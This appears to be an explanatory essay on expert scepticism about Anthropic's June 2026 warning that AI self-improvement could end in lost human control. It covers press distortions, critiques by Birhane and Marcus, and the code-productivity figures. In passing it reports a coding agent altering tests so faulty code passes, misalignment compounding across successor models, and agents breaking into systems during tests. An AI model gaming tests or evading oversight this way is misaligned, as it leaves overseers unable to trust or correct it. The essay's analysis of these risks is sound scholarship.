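# Expert skepticism of Anthropic's June 2026 warning about losing control of AI

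## What Anthropic warned of, and what the press reported

On 4 June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, a research group within the AI company Anthropic, warned in *When AI builds itself* that people might one day lose control of AI. The warning was part of a longer argument by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who presented evidence that AI was already speeding up AI development and reasoned that the trend could end in systems able to design their own successors. The paper made headlines in many countries, and researchers were quick to express scepticism. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that Anthropic had shown faster coding under human direction, not a system improving itself. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the call to slow down was genuine. Tom's Hardware reported both objections in *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control*. The dispute is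 partly about the paper's evidence, but it also arose because Anthropic, the reporters and the critics were not always discussing the same claim.

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that makes Claude, a family of AI models that people use as a chatbot and, increasingly, to write software. It has long presented itself as the AI developer that warns about AI. It is also a very large business, and Basu reported in *AI's great divergence* (2026) that it was due to make its stock market debut on 19 November 2026. Anthropic set up the Institute, led by co-founder Clark, to tell the public what the company learns as it builds frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. The Institute's staff of around 30 came from three existing Anthropic teams, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*, so the June paper is the company's account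 of its own work.

### The terms

An AI agent is a model that acts over many steps, for example by running code and using tools, instead of only answering a question. An agent given a bug report can search the code, try a fix, run the tests and try again if they fail.

Recursive self-improvement means an AI system designing and building its own more capable successor without human direction, and that successor doing the same. The idea goes back to 1965, when I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing, argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, since that is an intellectual activity too. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, with popularising the term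 "recursive self-improvement". Engineers who use Claude to write most of the code for the next Claude have not achieved it, however fast they work, as long as they decide what to build, because the definition requires that no human direct the process.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system does or pursues and what its developers intended. A coding agent that changes a test so its faulty program passes is misaligned in a small way.

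Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The International AI Safety Report 2026 discusses this as a future possibility. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises it as a "hypothesized" risk in which regaining control could be expensive or even impossible. Systems would first need certain abilities, including evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The agent that altered the test is not a case of loss of control, because its developers can read the change, reverse it and switch the agent off.

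### The argument of the June paper

Favaro and Clark start with a short history of work at Anthropic. Until 2023 people there wrote code and documents on laptops, as at any technology firm. Then they began to copy snippets of code out of chatbots. From 2025 agents could write and edit whole files, and they now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the timeline's final stage, dated "20XX?", agents build and train models.

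The paper divides building a frontier model into engineering (writing code, setting up the machinery, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results). In engineering, Favaro and Clark report, people still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. In research, Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running an experiment that someone else has specified well. A large gap remains in research judgment, which means choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. They cite public benchmarks and company figures, such as the estimate that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026.

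They conclude that "the human role is narrowing at each step in the AI development process". Once Claude's code is as good as an engineer's, engineers will stop writing code and only review it. If Claude then produces code faster than people can read it, review will limit the pace of development, a problem the company has already had. Once Claude can run experiments, people are left to decide which ones are worth running. If models learned to decide that too, they could direct the building of their successors.

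The argument depends on this last step, and Anthropic itself raised the obvious objection that the work still done by humans may be the work that matters most. Favaro and Clark concede that it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods could give a model good research judgment. Their cautious reply is that AI seldom advances through flashes of insight. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind all current frontier models, arrive years apart, and in between researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. Claude is good at that kind of work, so it could speed up research a great deal even if people always had to choose the direction. Their bolder reply is that models may eventually acquire research judgment, just as they learned to explain why a joke is funny. Recursive self-improvement requires the bolder reply to be right, and Favaro and Clark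 describe their evidence for that reply as "narrow".

Favaro and Clark then describe three possible futures. In one, the trend stalls because curves that look exponential flatten, judgment turns out not to come from more computing power and data, or chips and electricity run short. They include this future "for completeness" and do not think it likely, because every capability they can measure has so far followed the same upward curve. That reason is weakest for research judgment, which their argument most depends on and which is among the hardest abilities to measure.

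In another future, the gains compound while people continue to set research directions and judge results. Anthropic thinks the evidence favours this future, and Favaro and Clark write that "we're likely heading into this scenario". They still expect friction, citing Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly and the remaining tenth took as long as before, the whole process would be only ten times faster.

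In the remaining scenario, full recursive self-improvement, the supply of computing power would largely determine the pace of progress, and people would shift to overseeing and checking a "virtual lab" run by AI systems. Favaro and Clark call this "plausible" if technical trends continue and if AI systems develop the kind of ingenuity behind transformative human ideas. They worry about it more than about a stall but do not call it the most likely outcome.

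The paper discusses loss of control mainly in its account of this last future, as one of several possible outcomes. Favaro and Clark say they are least certain about what would happen to alignment in that future. Models might be well enough aligned, and good enough at research, to find solutions that people have missed, or wise enough to halt development if they found none. Or the "rare occurrences of misalignment present in today's models could compound" as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood "until we lose control of them".

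The danger they describe is that a model with a slight fault would help design, train and check the next model, which might inherit the fault or develop a worse one, while fewer and fewer people were in a position to notice. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* suggests that noticing would be hard because researchers cannot fully interpret even present models, and rely partly on the reasoning that models write out in plain English. Researchers would lose much of that help if future systems communicated mainly with each other, in code optimised for machines.

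The passage says that misalignment already occurs, though rarely, but the rest of it depends on a development that had not happened. Anthropic wrote in the paper's second paragraph: "We are not there yet, and recursive self-improvement is not inevitable." It added that this could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

### How the warning changed in the news

Most of the alarming headlines go back to one report from the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP), *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (Pigman, 2026). It opened by reporting that Anthropic had suggested a pause "as the latest models are beginning to show signs they could escape human control". Favaro and Clark had not written that models were showing such signs. They saw value in having the option to pause because society and alignment research needed time to keep up. Pigman's other quotations from the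 paper are accurate, but the sentence about signs is the reporter's own summary and is not in quotation marks.

Hürriyet Daily News' *AI models could escape human control, warns Anthropic* and TheJournal.ie's *Anthropic calls for global 'pause' of AI development* (2026) both carried that sentence. Readers could not tell from AFP's wording who had seen the signs. Editors at other outlets credited the observation to Anthropic, in the subheading of Geo News' *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026), in a photo caption in The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026) and in the summary for Good Morning America's *Anthropic urges pause in AI development, says industry needs 'brake pedal'* (2026).

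CNN's report, by Chris Isidore, stayed closer to the original. Isidore wrote that models "may soon" be able to develop themselves and that companies "risk losing control", and quoted the paper's statement that self-improvement "might increase the risks". Isidore made one point stronger. Favaro and Clark had written that self-improvement could arrive before institutions were ready, but Isidore wrote that the industry was "much closer" to it than anyone had expected. The stations that ran the story made larger changes. CP24's headline, *Anthropic warns that AI will soon be able to improve itself* (2026), changed "may soon" to "will soon". Isidore had applied "soon" to self-improvement, but ABC7 San Francisco's *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control* (2026) applied it to escape. ABC7 also added a summary that presented the signs as Anthropic's own finding, although nothing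 in Isidore's text supports this.

| Where the words appeared | What they said about control | Whose claim it appeared to be |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June paper | Misalignment "could compound" as models build successors, "until we lose control of them" | Anthropic's, about one possible future |
| Pigman, for AFP | The latest models "are beginning to show signs they could escape human control" | Unclear |
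| Geo News, subheading | Advanced systems "increasingly show signs of escaping human control" | Anthropic's ("Company warns") |
| The Straits Times, caption | The latest models "are beginning to show signs they could escape" | Anthropic's ("Anthropic says") |
| Good Morning America, summary | The latest models "are beginning to show signs they could escape" | Anthropic's ("saying") |
| ABC7 San Francisco, page summary | The most powerful models "are showing they could escape human control" | Anthropic's ("says") |

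AFP's sentence is hard to defend as shorthand for the rare misalignment that the paper reports in today's models. Misbehaviour that developers notice and can correct does not show that a model could escape their control, and Favaro and Clark did not conclude that it does. The agency's report also included lines that corrected the sentence. Further down, Hürriyet Daily News printed "We are not there yet", and TheJournal.ie quoted the statement that self-improvement "might increase the risks" of losing control. Readers who stopped at the headline or the opening sentence would have missed these lines.

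When the Institute released its research agenda in May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Anthropic was seeing "early signs" of AI helping to speed up AI research and development. Some reporters may also have seen a slightly different text of the June paper. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* quotes a sentence about systems building their successors "in the near future", where the paper on Anthropic's site has "in the future". But that difference concerns only the timing of self-improvement, and none of these reports quotes Anthropic as writing that models were showing signs of escape.

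Other outlets kept the warning conditional. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, led with self-improvement, and Scientific American reported that self-improvement "could increase the risk" of losing control. The German site heise online took the headline of *Skynet scenario* from the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, but the article presented loss of control only as a risk that self-developing AI would pose.

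Later commentary also stated the argument less precisely. In a column of 16 June, *Is Anthropic hallucinating when it calls for an AI development break?*, Tham (2026) wrote that Anthropic had announced that AI "has begun building itself". A caption to the column reduced the passage on compounding misalignment to a "minor error" that could send the technology out of control, and omitted the generations of successors over which misalignment would compound. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* put the breakthrough that might produce an uncontrollable model "perhaps two years away". The June paper gives no date. The closest is a forecast Clark made in May, reported by Axios, of a better than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. He gave no probability of losing control of that successor.

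### Three separate claims

By the time critics replied, at least three claims were circulating under Anthropic's name. They need different evidence, and an argument against one may not apply to the others.

Anthropic's firmest claim was that AI is already speeding up AI research, though how much is an open question. Tom's Hardware points out that the paper does not separate AI's contribution to progress from that of more computing power, more data and human-led research. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, later tried to estimate AI's contribution in a report that Anthropic commissioned. According to Salvaggio, METR attributed about 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark scores to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty".

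In *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, Marcus accepts that AI has already become a useful tool for writing code, but calls this "recursive self-improvement", a term Favaro and Clark use for something much more demanding. Marcus complains that Anthropic demonstrated the former and frightened people with the latter, and calls this "to some degree" a "bait and switch". Readers who don't notice that the term is used in two ways could think Marcus is conceding that AI already builds its own successors.

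The claim that self-improvement may come soon is a forecast. Techzine's *Anthropic's AI fearmongering isn't what it appears to be* objects that no evidence has emerged of today's kind of model "iterating upon themselves". This agrees with the June paper's description of the present. To challenge the forecast, a critic needs a reason to think that the trend will stop short. The most promising reason is the one Favaro and Clark gave themselves, that models may never acquire good research judgment.

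The claim that control is already slipping came from AFP's sentence and the versions that followed it. It does not depend on self-improvement, because an agent could evade its operators without designing a successor. Critics have often treated loss of control and self-improvement as a single fear. As late as 2 December, Higgins (2026), in *Hyster-AI*, began by dismissing the idea of models that "spiral out of human control" and went straight on to recursive self-improvement as the latest form of the same panic. Critics who object that the June paper contains no evidence of models escaping control are right, but they are answering AFP's sentence rather than the paper. Testing AFP's claim would require evidence of how models behave when their developers try to contain them, which Favaro and Clark's figures on code and experiments do not provide.

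## Abeba Birhane's objection in the Irish Examiner

Abeba Birhane, principal investigator of the AI accountability lab at Trinity College Dublin, called Anthropic's warning a "clever marketing trick" and "misleading and overly exaggerated". Cianan Brennan reported her remarks in the Irish Examiner on 6 June 2026, two days after the paper appeared, in *Anthropic call for AI pause a 'clever marketing trick'*. Her short statement combines doubts about what Claude can do with a complaint about how AI companies talk about responsibility, and the complaint could be fair even if the doubts are mistaken.

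Birhane is a cognitive scientist who founded the AI Accountability Lab in 2024. According to the lab, much of her research consists of auditing AI models and the huge datasets that companies use to train them. The MacArthur Foundation describes her life's work as showing that human decisions shape how models are designed and trained. When Trinity College Dublin announced the lab, it said the lab would study the corporate capture of regulation and work to hold "powerful entities accountable for technological harms". She therefore came to the June paper with a long-standing interest in the people behind AI systems.

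In February she had made a related case to a committee of the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas, that was examining truth and democracy in an "AI-driven world". The Irish Times' *AI-produced material online threatens to 'erode the foundations of democratic life'* (2026) reports that she called generative AI a "social disaster". Her main example was a deepfake video in which Catherine Connolly, then a candidate for president, appeared to withdraw from the election days before the vote. Tens of thousands of people saw it on Facebook before Meta removed it. Birhane told the committee that Facebook, Google and ChatGPT now operate in Ireland on the scale of infrastructure, with opaque algorithms and little accountability to the public, and she asked for active enforcement as well as regulation. Her evidence dealt with harm that had already happened and companies that the public could identify,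 not with self-improving AI.

### Whether Anthropic called Claude autonomous

Brennan writes that Birhane saw "no substantial evidence" for Anthropic's claims of "Claude's developing autonomy". Only the first phrase is a quotation from her, and neither she nor Brennan defines autonomy. The word can mean that a system carries out an assigned task without help, or that it chooses its own goals, which is a much larger claim.

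Anthropic did offer evidence for autonomy in the modest sense. Favaro and Clark cite METR's measurements of time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It was about four minutes for the best Claude model of March 2024 and 12 hours for a model released two years later. Favaro and Clark also report that Anthropic's staff correct Claude, redirect it or take over from it less often than they did a year earlier. A critic can dispute how much these findings prove, but calling them "no substantial evidence" is too strong, especially as an outside organisation produced the first.

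Birhane's objection is stronger if she meant that Claude does not choose its own goals. Favaro and Clark treat Claude's weakness at choosing goals as what separates current AI from a system that could design its successor, so she and Anthropic hardly disagree on this point.

She also objected that "they are presenting their AI systems as if they are fully autonomous". The June paper contains no such claim. Anthropic used the words "fully autonomously" to describe a system that it said did not yet exist. But some of Favaro and Clark's wording could give a hurried reader that impression. They label the current stage "Autonomous agents" in their timeline of work at the company. They write that Claude "shipped over 800 fixes" in April, and mention the engineer overseeing it only in the next sentence. They also conclude that setting the direction was "the only meaningful role a human played" in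 an experiment where agents worked on an AI safety problem, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The word "only" understates those two jobs, which are a large part of any research project.

Press coverage may explain some of the mismatch. Brennan wrote that Claude was developing about 80% of the "coding and upgrading" applied to it. Anthropic's figure covers only lines of code, which engineers direct and review. Brennan also wrote of an "increasing possibility" that systems could escape human control entirely, whereas Favaro and Clark had described this as one possible outcome of a future that might not arrive. Birhane's reply fits Brennan's version of the warning better than the June paper. It is unclear from the article whether she was responding to the paper or to a reporter's account of it.

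### Dependence on human verification

Birhane also argued that Anthropic's best models "continually need human verification for fine tuning". Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. Developers show the model examples of good answers, or have people or other models score its attempts, and the training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Birhane added that the systems are unreliable and that "layers of domain experts and contractors" verify their code.

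Much of this agrees with the June paper, since Anthropic would not have reported a bottleneck in code review if it had no need for human verification. The time-horizon measure also supports her point about reliability, because a model with a 12-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks of that length. Favaro and Clark say in a footnote that the trend looks the same at an 80% success rate, but a model that fails one task in five still needs its work checked.

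Anthropic has also begun using Claude for some of the checking. An automated reviewer reads each proposed change before it is added to the company's code, and Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai site. It would have missed the rest, which supports Birhane's objection. But the engineers who wrote that code had missed all of them, so the finding doesn't favour human checking either.

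Birhane's most useful addition is her point about contractors. Favaro and Clark discuss engineers and researchers but not the other people whose examples and judgments may go into fine-tuning, and this omission affects their conclusion that the human role is narrowing "at each step". If engineers spent fewer hours on each model while contractors spent more, some of the human work would have moved to people with less prominent jobs, and a chart of engineers' output would not show it. Birhane gave Brennan no figures for this labour, so her "continually" is also an assertion, though Anthropic is in a much better position to supply the numbers.

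Even if Birhane is right about all of this, AI's dependence on people in June 2026 does not refute a claim about where AI is heading. Suppose an engineer had to correct an agent ten times a day last year and has to correct it twice a day this year. The agent still needs the engineer and is not fully autonomous, but it needs four fifths fewer corrections, and the two that remain are not evidence that the number will stop falling.

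The same figures would not establish autonomy. The two remaining corrections may differ in kind from the eight that are no longer needed. The agent might have stopped making programming mistakes but still be unable to recognize when a whole approach is hopeless, in which case the last corrections could be needed for years. Even a count of zero would mean only that the agent could finish work that somebody else had chosen.

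Human involvement can also shrink without any improvement in the model. When an agent writes code faster than people can read it, a company under pressure may read less of it. The company would then record fewer human interventions, and the agent would look more independent only because people were watching it less closely. This possibility should trouble Anthropic as much as its critics, and it is a good reason to measure the quality of the unchecked work as well as the amount of checking.

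### Who answers for what a model does

The trick Birhane described concerns accountability and, despite the headline, has little to do with selling Claude. She told Brennan that Anthropic's people "want to abdicate responsibility to their own neural network", the kind of program Claude is. By her account, the warning takes responsibility away from the people who design the system and gives it "to a computer network". Her argument would deserve an answer even if every figure in the June paper were correct. Other critics accused Anthropic more directly of having a commercial motive.

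A model cannot pay compensation or appear before a parliamentary committee, but its developers can. They chose the training data, decided which tools the model could use and judged that it was ready for release. According to this argument, if the public comes to see a harmful result as something the model did, people may stop asking about those choices, letting the company escape questions it would face over any other product.

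Parts of the June paper are open to this criticism. In the passage on losing control, Favaro and Clark describe how misalignment "could compound" and models "build their successors", but they do not mention anyone at an AI company deciding to let this happen. Elsewhere they are clearer about human choice, writing that the future depends partly on "what we choose to do" and that companies and governments will face hard decisions about safety under competitive pressure. So they do not assign responsibility to Claude, but they also do not discuss liability or what a company would owe to people its models harmed. Their proposals concern alignment research and ways to verify that rival developers have slowed down.

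Domino and Weedon (2026) argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that this pattern is common in discussions of AI risk. They object to treating risk as an objective property of models, because people decide which risks to name and measure. They write that once risk looks like a technical problem, technical remedies get priority over rights and redress. The June paper fits this description fairly well, but that doesn't show that Favaro and Clark wrote it to avoid responsibility. Birhane's words "want to abdicate" attribute a motive to Anthropic, and Brennan reports no evidence for it.

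Her argument found more support over the summer, after AI agents broke into real companies' systems during tests. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said that talk of autonomy or intent let OpenAI "absolve themselves of any responsibility" while making its models look powerful. Cybernetic Forests' *The System From Nowhere* points out that reporters who wrote that the models "went rogue" left out OpenAI's decisions to remove the model's cybersecurity blocks and to test it on a machine with a live network connection. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in Anthropic's cases, a contractor called Irregular had misconfigured the tests. The standfirst of The Irish Times' *Humans must always be responsible for AI* (2026) says that agents act within parameters that people set, and that it is up to people to set them correctly.

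That principle is right about responsibility, but it can mislead people about danger. People may set the parameters badly, or fail to foresee what a system will do within them. In a discussion published by AIhub (2026), the computer scientist Tom Dietterich compared "rogue AI" to a program that damages a user's files before the user can stop it. He also believes that some old computer viruses still survive on the internet. A virus has no intentions and cannot choose goals, yet the person who wrote it may be unable to recall it, and people would still blame that person for the harm. Showing that Claude lacks autonomy therefore would not show that it will stay under control.

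A developer can therefore warn of a danger and still be answerable for it. Mathias Biilmann holds both views in *Natural pacing through human accountability* (2026). Biilmann writes that if staff at the software company Netlify attacked a competitor, even by accident, blaming the company's cloud platform would be no defence. Much like Birhane, Biilmann complains that people in AI describe disasters in which no human seems to take part. But Biilmann also thinks it is naive to ignore developers' fears about recursive self-improvement and disingenuous to dismiss them all as a manoeuvre, because the simpler explanation is that the developers are afraid.

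Joe Benton, for example, left Anthropic's safety team in August and was about to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) predicts that agents smarter than any human may exist within a couple of years, and fears that humanity may not survive the transition. Those fears are at least as severe as anything in the June paper, and they are Benton's reason to hold the companies to account.

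A public warning may even increase a company's legal exposure. In negligence cases, courts commonly ask whether the harm was foreseeable, and a developer that had published a description of the harm would find it hard to argue that it wasn't. If Anthropic's aim was to escape responsibility, the June paper was a risky way to do it. Birhane could still reply that legal exposure matters little unless regulators are willing to act, which was her point to the Oireachtas committee in February.

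### Other Irish reactions

Brennan also interviewed Ian Dodson, founder and chief executive of AICertified, a Dublin-based education platform, who read Anthropic's motives differently. In February President Trump had told US federal agencies to stop using Claude, after Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against its systems making autonomous decisions to kill people in war. Dodson thought the company had gained a reputation as the "good" AI developer and might now be trying to live up to it. He saw self-interest in this but did not object, because he believed the company's interests "have aligned with ours" in this case.

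Dodson took the technology's progress more seriously than Birhane did. He thought that AI might be reaching the point where people no longer need "to have their hand on the wheel", though he gave no more evidence for this than she gave against it. He considered an arms race more likely than an apocalypse. If AI threatened modern encryption, he argued, every company and country would want the same capability, as with nuclear weapons. This danger is closer to Birhane's concern with human choices than to the scenario of compounding misalignment, because it arises from people competing for a powerful tool and doesn't require a system to escape human control.

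On 5 June, a day before Brennan's article, Claire Byrne discussed the warning on Irish radio with Alan Smeaton, a professor of computing at Dublin City University, in Newstalk's *AI needs to be slowed down warns Anthropic co-founder* (2026). Newstalk published the conversation as audio, with a written introduction that describes Anthropic's warning but not Smeaton's opinion of it.

### What evidence a reader could ask for

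Birhane's last charge was that Anthropic's people "either don't have the evidence for what they're saying or they're not sharing it". A third possibility describes the June paper better. Anthropic had evidence for part of its argument and published it in summary. The part about losing control is a conjecture about systems that do not exist, so the company could not have been withholding direct evidence of it.

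Her complaint does apply to the summaries. Favaro and Clark give percentages, charts and some notes on method, but outsiders cannot inspect the work sessions behind them. They state that staff intervene less often than before but do not publish the rate. Their chart of successful sessions comes closest to showing it, because a session counts as a success only if the agent needed no corrections, but the AI grader for those sessions was itself a Claude model.

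Brennan does not report what evidence would satisfy Birhane, and "substantial" is vague. Based on her objections, readers could still reasonably ask Anthropic how many sessions it examined, how often a person stepped in, and whether that person was fixing a bug or changing the aim of the work. They could also ask how many hours contractors spend on each new model. Anthropic could publish these figures without releasing whole sessions, which it has good reason to withhold because they would expose its code and plans.

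Outside researchers would also need to check the figures, for instance by regrading a random sample of sessions without seeing the AI grader's verdicts. Anthropic has since moved some way towards this kind of access. Mark Neely, an adviser on AI governance, reports in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (2026) that the company announced in October that METR staff would work close to its own risk teams, using company hardware, offices and internal tools. Six had already started. METR will publish its own risk assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them. The company can require redactions only in categories set beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they are justified. Neely notes that Anthropic still decides what falls into those categories. The arrangement addresses much of the complaint about sharing, but a risk assessment need not include a measurement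 of autonomy.

That measurement couldn't rely on output, because an engineer who gives Claude better instructions may merge far more code while still making every important decision. For a better test, Anthropic could give agents a broad research aim and a fixed amount of computing power, then leave them without human direction for a day, a week and a month. Outside experts would compare the results with those of projects led by people, without knowing which were which. If the agents' work held up as the periods grew longer, Birhane's first objection would be hard to maintain. If it got worse without people to choose the next problem, she would have been right about the kind of autonomy that recursive self-improvement requires.

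## The code figures: does faster coding show self-improvement?

Most of the evidence Anthropic published about its own staff measures output. Four figures received most of the attention: Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's new code, engineers merged eight times as much code as before, research staff thought they were producing four times as much, and Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks. Critics mostly accepted the numbers but questioned what faster coding has to do with AI building its own successor. The answer depends a good deal on how Anthropic arrived at each figure.

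### How Anthropic counted

Programmers "merge" a change when they add it to the shared codebase, usually after tests and a review. Anthropic credits Claude with more than 80% of the lines its staff merged to production in May 2026, up from low single digits before it released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The count is probably conservative. Company leaders had put the share at 90% or more, though they included scripts and experimental code. Anthropic's tracking also misses some of Claude's lines, and some of the remainder came from automatic tools rather than people. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar share for his company in April, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Anthropic's figure measures who typed the code, so an engineer who decides what a program should do, hands the job to Claude and rejects two attempts before accepting the third adds nothing to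 the human share.

The eightfold figure is less clear, because Anthropic described its baseline in two ways. The paper's opening compares engineers' current output with 2021–2025, while the detailed passage compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, so an average that included 2025 would be higher, and eight times that average would be a larger increase. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who analysed the figure, puts output at 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025. Including that year could therefore raise the average by about 30% at most, and eight times the higher average would be roughly ten times the 2024 level. Techzine instead dated the increase from the start of 2025, and *RSI Is the New AGI* dated it from early 2023.

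Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity over quality. The company also said it does not reward people for writing more lines. That removes one reason for padding, but a model may still use more lines than a person would to do the same thing. In an early 2025 METR trial, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. METR's central estimate, which is shaky, was 1.83 times. If Claude's code were longer than a person's by that factor, the eightfold increase would shrink to about 4.4 times. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains more than about a factor of two. Claude was already writing most of the code when output was 2.5 times the baseline, and output then more than tripled.

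The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll in which Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams to compare their output using Mythos Preview, then its newest model, with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic sensibly told them to consider only the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless, because people with a quick assistant take on jobs they would otherwise have skipped. For example, Claude made 800 fixes in April that the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a human four years. Anthropic lists those fixes as work that would not have happened otherwise, so the four-year estimate is a poor measure of what they were worth.

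The 76% figure comes from Anthropic's examination of sessions in which its staff worked with Claude Code. A language model sorted the tasks into four levels of difficulty, and the AI grader, itself a Claude model, judged the results. On open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The rate on trivial tasks, which had less room to improve, rose from just under 80% to about 90% between September and May.

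One open-ended task began when a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computers. Claude tested settings one by one, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The work would normally take two or three days. This kind of task is easy to grade because a successful fix stops the crashes. Many open-ended tasks have no such signal, and if the engineer doesn't know what a correct answer looks like, the AI grader may not know either. A grader from the same family of models may also share the agent's blind spots, and a session can look successful because the user accepted a plausible wrong answer. These faults cast more doubt on the 76% figure than on the direction of the trend, though the trend may also reflect staff learning which jobs to give Claude. The task was also open-ended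 only in a limited sense, because the engineer had already decided that the fault was worth finding and left Claude to work out how to find it.

### Estimated speed and measured speed

Anthropic expected the true gain in March to be "somewhat lower" than the poll's fourfold median, and cited METR's research as a reason. In the early 2025 trial, METR let experienced open-source developers choose their own tasks, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but their tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

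That result concerns models that are long out of date, and METR has struggled to update it. When METR (2026) ran a second trial from August 2025, the ten developers who returned took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both margins of error included no effect. METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because the people who gained most from AI were the least willing to be tested without it. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20.

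Surveys avoid that difficulty but depend on people's judgment of their own work. Early in 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI made their tasks and, separately, how much more valuable it made their work. The median answers were 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording. The answers could differ because a researcher might use AI to build in an hour a data dashboard that would have taken a week but hardly matters to the project. METR guesses that people who answer Anthropic's surveys count the full time saved on such tasks. The March poll's wording should have excluded these tasks, but Anthropic concedes that many respondents may not have thought the question through. If Anthropic's researchers answered as METR's respondents did, a fourfold gain in speed would correspond to very roughly a 1.9- to 2.7-fold gain in value.

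Even the lower answers may be too high. METR's own employees, who know about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

Anthropic's poll was at least larger than the surveys the company reported for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which each had fewer than 20 respondents. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the report's staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR has since recommended that AI companies ask managers such questions instead, since they may judge the value of other people's work more soberly.

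METR's latest study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, timed people's work instead of asking for their opinions. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud gave every participant eight hours of working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. They randomly assigned people to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single, easily scored task, and it compared a new model with an older one, so it cannot confirm or refute the fourfold estimate, which compared AI with no AI. It does show a newer model saving people a lot of time on a piece of AI engineering.

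### The objection that coding is not self-improvement

Even a perfectly measured speed-up would not answer Marcus's objection. His "bait and switch" complaint rests on his view that Anthropic had shown only faster coding, "entirely under human control". That is a fair description of the four figures, because in each case people chose the work and Anthropic measured how quickly or how well they and Claude did it. Results on assigned work, however many there are, cannot show that Claude would choose the right work for itself.

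It is less clear whether Anthropic switched one thing for another. The June paper bases its claim that Claude may be acquiring research judgment mainly on a separate test, in which Claude suggested next steps for real research sessions. But the paper's opening defines recursive self-improvement and then, a few sentences later, gives the eightfold figure as its one example of AI speeding up AI development. A reader could easily take that figure as evidence of recursive self-improvement, so Marcus has a point about the presentation.

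Marcus also argues that nobody needs to panic because artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do anything a human can do without help, is harder than self-improvement and will require new ideas. The coding tool he calls self-improvement is indeed a long way from general intelligence. But a system might design its own successor and still be bad at many things people do. The danger Anthropic described requires skill at AI research. General intelligence would be enough for that, but Marcus gives no argument that it is necessary.

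Marcus makes a better argument in a postscript to the same article. He credits the progress in coding largely to harnesses, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out its plans, and thinks that simply training bigger models has mostly stopped working. Techzine similarly points out that people invented the harnesses, the methods that let models reason at length and the standard ways of connecting models to other software. If the gains came from human inventions, Anthropic cannot assume that they will continue without human inventors. But a harness is a program, and writing programs is what Claude does best. Anthropic's figures don't show how much Claude contributed to the recent improvement in harnesses.

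The mathematician Giansiracusa, told that AI now writes most of Anthropic's code, replied that this suggests the technology is helpful, and not "a great leap", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Giansiracusa was agnostic about the future: "Maybe things will speed up; maybe it won't." This is a reasonable reading of a line count, because software tools can make a firm more productive without being close to designing their own replacements.

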